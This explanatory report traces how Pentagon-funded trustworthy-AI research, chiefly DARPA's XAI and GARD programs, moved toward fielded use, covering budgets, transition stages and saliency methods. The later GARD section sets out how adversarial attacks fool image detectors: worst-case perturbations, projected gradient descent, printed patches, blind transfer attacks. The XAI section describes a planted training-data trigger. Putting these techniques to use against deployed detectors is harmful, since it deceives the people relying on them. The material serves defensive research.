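# What became of the Pentagon's research on trustworthy AI: from research programs to fielded military systems

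## How defense research reaches the forces, and what counts as transition

Since about 2016 the US Department of Defense has paid for research on trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI): methods for explaining a model's outputs, for defending it against deception, and for keeping a vehicle safe while software trained on data steers it. Much of this research ran at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds programs of a few years each and does not field systems itself. Whether such work ever matters to a pilot or a test engineer depends on transition, the handover of a research result to an organization that will pay for it, maintain it and use it. The handover has its own budget codes, offices and vocabulary. (Since September 2025 the department has also gone by a secondary name, the Department of War.)

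### Assurance and capability

A capability is something a system can do for its user, such as finding armored vehicles in drone video. Assurance is the evidence, together with the methods that produce it, that gives grounds for thinking a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. If developers trained a vehicle detector on footage from clear days and a unit wants to use it on a foggy morning, the program will still draw boxes around what it identifies as vehicles, but the unit won't know whether to trust them without further testing. Someone has to film or simulate fog, measure how many vehicles the detector misses as visibility falls, decide how many misses are too many, and write the limit down where the unit will see it.

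Capability and assurance work are not fully separate. Retraining the detector on foggy footage improves the capability, but only assurance work can establish that it did. Some assurance is also software that runs during operation, such as a monitor that measures visibility and switches the detector off below the limit. This matters for transition because a monitor can be installed on the drone, unlike a study of how the detector performs in fog.

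### From research money to a budget line

Pentagon budget documents classify research funding by type of work. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists eight categories, coded 6.1 to 6.8. The department groups basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3) as science and technology. The other categories are component development and prototypes (6.4), development and demonstration of whole systems (6.5), management support (6.6), work on systems already in operation (6.7) and software pilot programs (6.8). The department buys finished products with a separate appropriation, procurement.

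The department requested nearly $180 billion for fiscal year 2026, including a little over $20 billion for science and technology and more than $40 billion for the 6.4 category alone, according to *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. A project that moves from 6.3 to 6.4 usually changes owner. The research manager's funding ends at that point, so someone with another source of funding has to want the result.

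Engineers use a second scale, the nine technology readiness levels, to describe how mature a technology is. GAO's *Best Practices* set out the levels in an appendix in 2006. At level 1, a researcher has observed a basic principle. Level 3 is a proof of concept in the laboratory, level 6 is a prototype that works in a "relevant environment", level 7 is one that works in an operational environment, and level 9 is a system proven on real missions. The scale was developed around hardware and fits AI a little awkwardly. The fog detector might be at level 7 in clear weather and level 4 in fog, so its readiness level means little until someone specifies the environment. Specifying the environment and testing the detector in it is assurance work.

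People in the field call the gap between defense research and acquisition the valley of death. Part of the gap is a disagreement about maturity. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) quotes GAO as saying that buyers may want a more mature technology than the research community is willing to fund. But buyers sometimes accept immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's rapid acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, although the pathway is meant to take five years. A service that wants a system badly enough will evidently start before the technology is ready and face delays later.

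The rest of the gap comes from budget timing. Research organizations and the services list their proposed projects in a planning document called the program objective memorandum, and almost two years can pass before the money arrives. A research team that finishes a good prototype this autumn will therefore have funds available only if some office requested them two years ago, without knowing whether the prototype would work. To help close this gap, the Pentagon has a fund called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, which buys first production runs from small or nontraditional companies whose products have finished development. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, testified to a House subcommittee that the fund delivered more than $800 million across 32 projects in a year (Michael, 2026, *On Science and Technology Posture*). The average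 was about $25 million a project, for products such as sensors and communications systems. A test method probably would not qualify, since it has no production run to buy.

The far side of the valley is the program of record, an acquisition effort with an approved requirement that sets out why the military needs the technology, its own budget line to keep the money coming, and a manager responsible for the result. In *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Brian Katz describes a second valley just before this point. He argues that many young defense companies now get from prototype to production but then stall on yearly discretionary purchases in the tens of millions of dollars, when a program of record would bring $100 million or more over several years. Katz works for one of those companies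 and has an interest in the diagnosis, but the mechanism is plausible because the commands that try a new tool rarely control long-term budgets, and the program offices that do must usually cut something old to make room.

GAO's 2026 review supports this point. Research officials described several cases in which a combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field of warfare) asked for a technology that was ready, but no service had budgeted for it. One was the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture for targeting. The research office built the prototype itself because it was unclear which service should lead the effort. Officials say the network is now on its way to becoming an Air Force program of record.

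The transition partner is the organization that agrees to take over a research result, ideally well before the research ends. It may be a service laboratory, a program office, a central Pentagon office or a prime contractor, which is the company that holds the main contract for a military system and integrates the work of others. The prime contractor can be decisive for software, because its engineers choose what goes into the build unless the contract specifies otherwise.

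The average major program now takes over 12 years to deliver a capability. In 2025 the services began rewriting their rules on requirements and on managing groups of programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, found that the planned reforms still would not let the managers of those groups make trade-offs freely, partly because the services hesitate to give them that power.

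### DARPA and the CDAO

DARPA is meant to work at the early end of this path. Its programs typically last three to five years, and its job is to create technological surprises for others and prevent them for the United States. DARPA says that planning for transition starts before a program launches and that results can transition by several routes. For example, a demonstrated military capability may become a program of record, or a technology may go to the civilian market first and return to the military cheaper and better. But GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) found that the agency treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to program managers, who got little training in it, and that periodic program reviews did not regularly examine the transition strategy. Both accounts can be true, because a manager can write a transition plan at the start that senior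 officials never review.

The obvious office to receive AI research inside the Pentagon is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, calls the CDAO a "natural transition partner" because tools it receives might spread across the whole department. He was discussing a handover of defenses against deceptive inputs. The CDAO also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which builds shared software for testing AI models.

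The CDAO's forerunner, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. A December 2021 memo ordered the creation of the CDAO to succeed it, and the new office, formed in 2022, reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DARPA. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion and gives both sides of the argument. Feinberg's memo promised tighter links between research, engineering and use in operations. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied that moving an office away from the deputy secretary signals to the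 force that its work is not a priority. Senior officials had reportedly said that the same reporting line had earlier weakened the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Congress directed in the defense act for fiscal 2024 that the unit's director report straight to the secretary. By May 2026, Michael was telling Congress that this unit had also come under his leadership.

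The move put DARPA and its most likely customer for AI tools under the same under secretary, which should make it easier for DARPA to hand over its work. Passing that work on to the military services is no easier than before, because the under secretary does not control what the Army, Navy and Air Force buy. Officials in the under secretary's office told GAO that they see only top-line figures for the services' research budgets and usually have less than two weeks to review them. GAO suggested that Congress let the office certify whether those budgets are adequate, but all three military departments objected.

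Assurance research also seems to fall outside the new chief's priorities. Michael described his mandate as "not to produce white papers or to admire small-scale pilot programs", and much assurance research ends in something close to a white paper. The DARPA work he praised was in battlefield medicine, heavy-lift drones and off-road robots. The Pentagon's staffing suggests a similar ordering of priorities. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office charged in 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

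In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after a September executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order does not mark a technical milestone, and the office's head, Cameron Stanley, said that programs and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. The practical change so far is that it is harder to find out which manager is responsible for a given tool. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and a deputy, whereas earlier versions also listed other officials.

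### How well anyone has counted

DARPA's overall transition rate would be a useful yardstick for the AI cases, but nobody seems to have a trustworthy figure. GAO tried to get one in its 2015 review of the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. It could not report a rate because DARPA defined and assessed transition too inconsistently, though it did conclude that there had been successes.

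GAO reviewed documents from ten randomly selected DARPA programs and identified four factors that had helped technologies transition. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the planned technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally evident when a program began. The other two, active collaboration with possible transition partners and the achievement of clearly defined technical goals, appeared once work was under way.

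The sample is only ten programs, all of which had run to completion, so it leaves out the ones that DARPA cancelled. The auditors also knew how each program had turned out when they read its files, which makes early demand easier to spot in the successful ones. I would not rely on the ranking of the factors. It is no surprise that demand should matter, but it takes an unusual form for assurance. A commander may ask for a detector, but someone whose job is to doubt it has to ask for proof that it works in fog.

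GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess transition strategies at its program reviews, give its managers more training in transition, and publish more technical data on completed programs. The Pentagon replied in August 2016 that the director already took part in transition discussions, that tailored training suited managers who stay only a few years, and that it did not want to require DARPA to use public repositories such as the agency's experimental Open Catalog. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

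The Pentagon has since tried to track transition more closely, but its data remain incomplete. Transition had generally meant getting a technology into an acquisition program. An August 2022 memo widened the official definition to include fielding a new capability, or passing a technology to industry or another government agency. The wider definition is fairer to research that helps indirectly, but it also makes it easier to declare success. In February 2024 the research and engineering office set up a Transition Tracking Action Group to follow technologies across the department, and that work was still under way in August 2025. An official there estimated that the office's data collection captures 70 to 80 percent of the services' ongoing technology projects.

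Some Pentagon programs report high transition rates. Three prototyping programs under the research chief counted 42 of 50 projects as transitioned in fiscal 2023, or 84 percent, and the two with data for 2024 counted 11 of 14. A transition means that a prototype went to a service's program of record, while "no transition" means that it failed technically or did not inform any service program. A prototype that informed a program without joining it fits neither definition, and the published figures do not show how such projects were counted. In the largest of the three programs, the services typically pay at least half the cost, so projects have a customer from the start, which DARPA's programs often lack.

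A 2013 GAO review found that Pentagon transition programs reported an average success rate of over 70 percent but generally did not track projects after handing them over. About a quarter of the projects had gone to test centers and similar places for more development, which may or may not have led to use by the forces. In 2025, GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* still recommended that the unit set performance goals and metrics for its latest strategy.

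*Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a study by Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson that DARPA commissioned in 2001, lists 124 programs that had transitioned. More usefully, the researchers took eighteen efforts that DARPA had begun in fiscal 1991, chosen without regard to outcome, and followed each one until it delivered a product, ended or continued under a military service. Because the efforts were not selected for success, they can be used to calculate a transition rate. No comparable public study exists for the AI programs of the past decade, so the evidence on those is limited to case histories.

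### Five stages of transition

"Transitioned" can mean anything from a download link to a device in a cockpit, so this report sorts the cases into five stages. A question distinguishes each stage from the one below it, with the fog study as the example.

| Stage | Question that decides it | The fog study at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Released openly | Can an outsider download the result, or read enough to rebuild it? | The foggy footage and the scoring code are on a public website |
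| 2. Funded by a receiving office | Does an organization other than the original research funder spend its own money on it? | A service laboratory pays engineers to maintain the code |
| 3. Used to test a particular military system | Can one name the system, and did the test concern that system and no stand-in? | Testers run the code on the detector of a named Army drone |
| 4. Required or budgeted by a program of record | Would dropping it breach a requirement or contract, or leave a budget line without its purpose? | The drone program must show a maximum miss rate in fog |
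| 5. Running in a fielded system | Do operational units have it on equipment they use? | A visibility monitor from the study switches the detector off in fog |

The first two stages are the easiest to confuse. Stage 2 requires an office to commit money or staff, so an announcement that it has received some software does not qualify. At stage 3, a public benchmark of civilian photographs does not count, even if the sponsor is military. A capability is something to try out more than something to test with, so the equivalent for a capability is a trial on a named system. Stage 4 requires documents that bind a program manager, so general guidance that "encourages" a practice is not enough.

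The scale applies to each output separately, since one program may leave behind both an abandoned website and a tool in daily use. Each output is placed at the highest stage that public evidence supports, even if it skipped a lower one. For example, a contractor's proprietary monitor could reach a fielded aircraft without its code ever becoming public. Some results reach no stage. Because classified use leaves no public trace, every placement is a minimum. A placement may also lapse, as when a receiving office stops paying and only the public code remains.

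The five-stage scale is biased against test methods. A detector or a run-time monitor can reach stage 5, but a test method, such as a fog study, can go no higher than stage 4 because it is used before a system is fielded.

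## Explainable AI: eleven research teams and the toolkit they left

Early AI programs reasoned in explicit logical steps, which they could print as a rough explanation of their answers. A neural network computes its answer using many learned numbers, and printing them does not explain the answer to a person. DARPA began its Explainable AI program (XAI) in May 2017 to address this problem, and the program ran for four years.

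*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by program manager David Gunning and evaluation lead David Aha, defines explainable AI by three abilities: the system can explain its rationale to a human user, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. The third ability is the hardest and the closest to assurance. If a drone's vehicle detector had it, the operator would know before takeoff that the detector fails in fog. An operator given only the reasons for each detection would have to work that out.

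The program was for people who must act on a machine's output without being able to see how the machine produced it, and it covered two problem areas. In data analysis, an intelligence analyst gets recommendations from software that sifts video and other media, and must decide which to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator directs a simulated drone or vehicle that learned its behavior by trial and error (reinforcement learning), reviews what it did, and decides which missions to give it next.

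In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told prospective bidders to expect eight to twelve technical teams, each funded at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA picked eleven, which at those rates would cost $9 million to $22 million a year. Each team had to build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. The program was to produce a software toolkit that others could develop further for defense and commercial use.

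| Lead organization | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks with a readable structure, and second networks that justify the first | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models of a network, presented as narratives | Both |
| UCLA | Graphs that break a scene or task into parts, causes and aims | Both |
| Oregon State | Tools for inspecting the decisions of game-playing agents | Autonomy |
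| PARC | A shared vocabulary for users and a simulated drone | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Readable policies, and tracing a choice back to training data | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers accompanied by the visual evidence for them | Data analysis |
| Raytheon BBN | Answers with arguments, similar cases and rejected alternatives | Data analysis |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that users can query and correct | Data analysis |
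| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic complex ones | Data analysis |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach a user how a model decides | Data analysis |

Berkeley's partners included Boston University, where the longest-lived method came from, and Kitware, the upstate New York software company that later built the toolkit. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

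### The user studies

DARPA decided early that no automatic score could establish whether an explanation works, so the teams had to test their explanations on people. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the program's second manager, reports about 12,700 participants. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked alone, many through online labor markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

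The evaluation plan called for up to four versions of each experiment: a system that explained everything, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a conventional system for comparison. Gunning and Aha list five measures. Researchers could score an explanation against fixed criteria, ask users how satisfied they were with it, test users' mental models (for instance by asking what the system would do next), and measure how well users performed the task. The fifth measure was appropriate trust, meaning that users rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so an explanation that raises trust in both cases fails.

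People preferred systems that provided explanations, but Turek reports that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. But reading an explanation takes mental effort, which could lower performance. Berkeley's team found that letting users give a driving system advice raised their trust well above the level that explanations alone achieved.

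Some individual experiments are more informative than these averages. Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on a system that flags collapsed lungs in medical images and shows similar examples to explain its results. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition itself, so they apparently did learn from the examples how it behaves. Charles River Analytics tested its causal narratives on 22 people working with a pedestrian classifier. Their trust went up, but they got no better at predicting what the classifier would do. If that result is typical, it's a warning, because a persuasive but useless explanation would raise trust without improving prediction.

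Oregon State tested explanations of an agent playing a strategy game. Only users who saw both a map of what influenced the agent and bars showing its expected rewards understood it significantly better than users who saw no explanation. The bars helped users predict the agent's next move more than the map did, and results varied widely within every group.

It is hard to estimate from these studies how much explanations help in general. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems in the second phase, but let them work on a variety of problems instead. This broadened the set of experiments but ruled out direct comparison between methods. About 85 percent of the participants were unsupervised, and crowd workers judging photographs are a poor substitute for trained imagery analysts.

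The program weakened one of its starting assumptions, that more explainable models must be less accurate. Berkeley's team used an explanation method to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and corrected the classifier's answer when it wasn't. This raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, a small gain, but one that a program office can count as added capability.

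### Saliency by random masking

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which regions mattered to a model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a paper from Boston University that DARPA's program partly funded, make one by covering random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the model's score each time. (RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation.) The regions that tend to be visible when the score is high are the important ones. The formula for the whole map is

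$$S = \frac{1}{N \cdot E[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i) \cdot M_i$$

Here I is the image and N is the number of masks. Mᵢ is the i-th mask, a grid with a 1 where a pixel stays visible and a 0 where it goes black. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and f is the model's score for the object in question, between 0 and 1. E[M] is a mask's average value at a pixel, which for these masks is the chance that the pixel stays visible. S is the resulting map, with one value per pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's value as the model's average score over the masks that keep that pixel.

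Take an image of four pixels. Pixel A shows the cab of a truck, B its cargo bed, and C and D the road. Each pixel has an even chance of staying visible, so E[M] is 0.5, and four random masks give these scores for "truck":

| Mask | Visible pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.9 |
| 2 | A, C | 0.7 |
| 3 | B, D | 0.3 |
| 4 | C, D | 0.1 |

The divisor N·E[M] is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Pixel A is visible in masks 1 and 2, so its value is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.2 for D. The map correctly ranks the cab first and the cargo bed second.

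It also contains an error. Suppose the model's score starts at 0.1, a visible cab adds 0.6, a visible cargo bed adds 0.2, and the road adds nothing. Then C and D should tie, and C came out ahead only because it shared a mask with the cab. With all sixteen possible masks, A and B keep their values of 0.8 and 0.6, while C and D both come to 0.5. A small sample of masks therefore produces noise, and Petsiuk and colleagues report noisy maps, especially when an image contains objects of different sizes. A pixel with no influence gets the model's average score, here 0.5, instead of zero, so the colors rank regions within one image, and no fixed value marks a region as important.

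An image has too many pixels to mask one by one, and scattered black dots can confuse a classifier in ways unrelated to the object. RISE therefore draws masks on a coarse 7-by-7 grid, enlarges them with soft edges to the size of the image, and shifts each by a random amount. The Boston team used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

To check the maps, the team deleted pixels from each image in order of the importance the map assigned them and measured how quickly the model's score fell. A fast drop gives a small area under the curve and means that the map found the pixels the model was using. On a standard network, the area averaged 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a popular method that needs access to the network's internals. In one of the team's examples, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map highlighted the one black sheep in the flock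 as the source of the error.

A classifier gives one score per category, but a detector produces a long list of boxes, so there is no single f to put into the formula. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with a version called D-RISE. It takes the box to be explained, runs the detector on each masked image, and finds the most similar box in the output. Similarity is the product of three numbers: how far the two boxes overlap, how closely their category scores agree, and how confident the detector is that the new box contains any object. This product replaces f as the mask's weight, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.36.

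A tester can also supply a box that the detector did not produce, to examine an object it missed. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, yet the map highlighted the straps. The network had apparently picked up the relevant features and lost the object at a later step. That suggests a different repair from the one needed when the map highlights nothing.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one common detector and 170 seconds for another, on a data-center graphics processor of the time. That is acceptable in a test laboratory but too slow for someone watching live video. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. According to XAITK's documentation, such methods still work when security or a contract forbids exposing the model. Pentagon testers who receive a contractor's proprietary detector are often in that position, which probably helps explain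 why this method outlasted more ambitious ones.

### What the toolkit kept

On March 31, 2021, as the program was ending, an Air Force Research Laboratory contracting office awarded Kitware $936,794 to build the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), according to a contract notice, SAM Daily's *XAITK* (2021). DARPA sponsored the work, so the award continued research funding and was not yet adoption by anyone else.

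*XAITK* (2021) gives the project two goals: to gather the program's results in one public place, and to pick out the operationally relevant ones and help them reach interested partners. A website with a searchable collection of code, data and papers served the first goal. The collection is varied. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* includes both data sets for testing whether a system answers questions about images consistently and a package for interpreting neural networks. For the second goal, Kitware built two software frameworks, one for data analysis and one for autonomy, that let developers plug in methods from different teams.

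The part that went furthest is a package called xaitk-saliency. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) lists its five algorithms: RISE, D-RISE, an older method that slides a blank patch across the image, one for image search, and one for agents trained by reinforcement learning. All five alter the input and measure how the output changes, so they fit a common software design in which a user can swap one part for another. The package does not include Charles River's causal narratives, the logic models from Dallas or the teaching examples from Rutgers. Those approaches differ too much from one another to share an interface, and several require access to a model's internals or changes to how it is built.

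The intended users also changed. DARPA had started with analysts and operators, but Hu and colleagues, all of Kitware, name data scientists, researchers and machine learning practitioners as the package's main users. Their leading example is a choice between two detectors for drone footage with fairly similar accuracy (30.8 and 25.9 on a standard scale). The maps showed that one detector recognized pedestrians mainly by the head and feet, and the other by the torso. A tester who knows this can guess which detector will miss people standing behind a low wall, and then test the guess by filming that situation.

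This made XAITK a test tool, and a Pentagon office was looking for such tools. Kitware says its work on explainable and ethical AI led to a $1.7 million contract for open-source software to test AI across the department. The CDAO then took over XAITK's funding through JATIC, where it is one of several products. In November 2024, Kitware announced a further one-year award of $2.2 million for XAITK and a companion toolkit that tests how well vision models perform under changed conditions (Kitware, 2024). Even shared between two toolkits, the award is larger than the entire contract that built XAITK's first version.

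The funding puts xaitk-saliency at stage 2. It does not reach stage 3, because Kitware's announcements name no military system tested with it. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) treats the move to "more operational environments" as future work.

### Autonomy and the psychology of explanation

The autonomy half of the program left less behind. XAITK began with a framework for it, but by late 2024 Kitware described the toolkit as focused on computer vision, and the package's documentation still listed only one algorithm for learned agents. Oregon State researchers had contributed that algorithm after demonstrating it on Atari games. The most likely reason for the imbalance is demand, since the military already had image detectors that needed testing but had fielded hardly any agents trained by reinforcement learning.

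Some work continued under small contracts. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* describes an Army-sponsored project with Kitware to help people judge how agents perform in particular environments. It explicitly builds on the DARPA program and the toolkit, so it reaches stage 2, though only as a first-phase small-business project. Charles River Analytics reports in *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* that it won $1.8 million from the Air Force Research Laboratory for a framework to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. The company worked on the same problem in XAI, but it is unclear how much of that work carried over.

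One of the more striking results in autonomy was a procedure for finding faults in an AI agent, which Oregon State researchers adapted from the after-action review, the structured debrief that armies use after an exercise. People who followed it were on average almost six times as likely to find any given bug as people who did not. Because the procedure is more like a training course than a Python package, it doesn't fit naturally in a software toolkit.

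The psychology team had a similar difficulty. DARPA had asked it to summarize theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model that predicts how well an explanation will work, and check the model against the other teams' results. The summary appeared as the *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019). The computational model proved too ambitious, so the team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation changes a user's mental model, then the user's performance, and eventually the user's trust. The Naval Research Laboratory used these models to evaluate the technical teams.

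Afterwards the psychologists turned to advice on how to run such evaluations. Clancey's list of his work with the team, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, includes ten recommendations for developing and assessing AI systems, presented at a command-and-control symposium in 2022, and a 2023 article on the "minimum necessary rigor" for testing people and AI together. These publications are at stage 1. They could matter a good deal to a test office that adopted them, but they offer no product to buy or maintain.

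### Whether a map can tell an operator when to trust

An operator with a few seconds to decide wants to know whether a detection is correct, but a saliency map shows only which pixels produced it. If a detector mislabels a tractor as a tank, the map may still look sensible because it highlights the tractor. Some maps don't even reflect the model. When researchers outside the program scrambled the weights of trained networks, several widely used saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before.

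Petsiuk and colleagues answered the second complaint by running the scrambling test on D-RISE, and its maps degraded, as they should. They also planted a fault by putting a colored dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant in a set of training images and training a detector on the result. When they moved the dot around in new images, the detector reported hydrants in empty background, and the maps highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that the method can expose a shortcut a model has learned, at least when the shortcut is a visible mark and someone is looking for it.

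There is less evidence on trust. The same researchers took 242 objects that a strong and a weak detector had both identified correctly, and asked 32 online workers which detector's map gave the better explanation. The workers favored the stronger detector in 50.2 percent of responses and the weaker one in 27.4 percent. So maps help show to some extent which of two models is better, even when their answers agree. But the experiment left out cases where a detector was wrong, which are the cases an operator worries about. Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is more encouraging, but it covers many kinds of explanation, not just maps, and the operator still has to notice the error under time pressure.

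The program's researchers replied more broadly that users should not have to rely on any single display. According to the psychology team, users learn when to trust a system by exploring how it decides and performs, especially near the limits of its competence, and a map is one tool for doing so. This position is reasonable, and it means that most of the work happens in training and testing before a mission. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend maps for checking a model before use, but they warn that maps can mislead. They leave open whether the quality of a model's maps predicts how well it will cope with new conditions, which is the key question for the detector in fog.

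Later papers still discuss the method but have not settled this question. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of ways to explain object detectors, credits RISE with smooth maps that are "more consistent with human explanation". Petsiuk and colleagues had warned in 2018 against judging maps by that standard. A classifier may recognize a car partly by the road beneath it, and a map that faithfully highlights the road will look wrong to the person checking it.

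## Defending AI against deception: the GARD program and its software

An opponent who has studied a detector can deliberately make it fail, often by changing the image much less than fog does. DARPA funded research on this problem from 2019 to 2024 through a program named Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) introduced the program with the example of a slightly altered stop sign. A person would still see a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

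Each new defense had prompted an attack that got around it. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), noted a growing suspicion among researchers that defense might be harder than attack.

### The worst change within a limit

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an AI system's input that makes it give a wrong output. Without a limit on the change the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with one of a cow. Researchers therefore set a limit and look for the most damaging change within it:

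$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here x is the image, y the correct answer and f the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change δ has one value per pixel, and the condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right under every permitted change:

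$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds for image i and 0 if it fails, and n is the number of images.

For a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to find. Take an image of three pixels with brightness a, b and c, and a classifier that computes 2a − 3b + c and answers "vehicle" when the result is positive. An image with brightness 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.5, so the answer is "vehicle". Now let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.1. The best move is to darken a and c and brighten b, which lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The new score is −0.1, and the vehicle is gone. The same budget shifts any image's score by up to 0.6 in the direction the attacker wants:

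| Image | Correct answer | Score | Score after the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Vehicle | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | No vehicle | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | No vehicle | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The classifier gets images 1, 2 and 3 right, so its ordinary accuracy is 75 percent. Under attack, it still gets only images 2 and 3 right, so its robust accuracy is 50 percent.

Real images are far more vulnerable because they have so many pixels. Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels and multiplies each by a weight of plus or minus 0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the score by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.1. A detector can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attacker. DARPA left general robustness to noise out of GARD for this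 reason.

Neural networks have no such simple formula, so the attacker has to search. In the standard method, projected gradient descent, a program calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, trims the result back inside the limit and repeats. The search can miss the worst case, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. A defense that only makes the search less effective will score well at first, but its score will fall when someone uses a better search.

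DARPA saw promise in adversarial training, in which developers run a search like this during training and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. The method protects against any attack within the chosen limit, but it is slow and does not help against other kinds of changes.

### Printed patches

An attacker in the field usually can't edit a drone's camera data, but can put something where the camera will see it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to fool image-recognition software in this way. It may cover only a small part of the scene, but the attacker can use any colors within that area. Because the camera might see the patch from near or far, at an angle or in shade, the attacker typically optimizes the pattern over many simulated views. Turek said a sticker could cause software to mistake a tank for a school bus or miss it altogether, DefenseScoop reported.

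The attacker may not need a copy of the detector. In what DARPA calls a blind attack, the attacker designs the pattern against a different model and relies on it to work on the target too. Keeping a military detector secret is therefore not enough to protect it. Physical attacks also get past any defense that only guards data already inside the system.

### The teams and their four public outputs

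DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month program in three phases. Several teams would develop theory and defenses, and one team would build a test bed to evaluate them. No organization could win both kinds of contract, so none would evaluate its own defense. Intel led one of the defense teams, working with Georgia Tech on object detection in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*.

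The call for proposals described GARD as basic research. It ruled out attacks on military systems and work on military data sets, and asked for test scenarios that did not imitate any particular Defense Department system. This presumably made the results easier to publish, but anyone who wanted to use them on a drone would have to adapt them.

In December 2021 the program made its evaluation tools public. DARPA (2021) lists four of them, from a group that included Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization.

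Two Six, a contractor in Arlington, Virginia, developed the test bed, Armory. A researcher writes a configuration file that specifies a data set, a model, an attack and a defense. Armory then runs the combination in a container, a packaged software environment that behaves the same on different machines. Attacks and defenses follow a standard format, so a user can swap one without rewriting the rest.

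That format comes from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a programming library of attacks and defenses. ART covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract private information from it. The library predates GARD, but Bruce Draper, then the program's manager, said GARD "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

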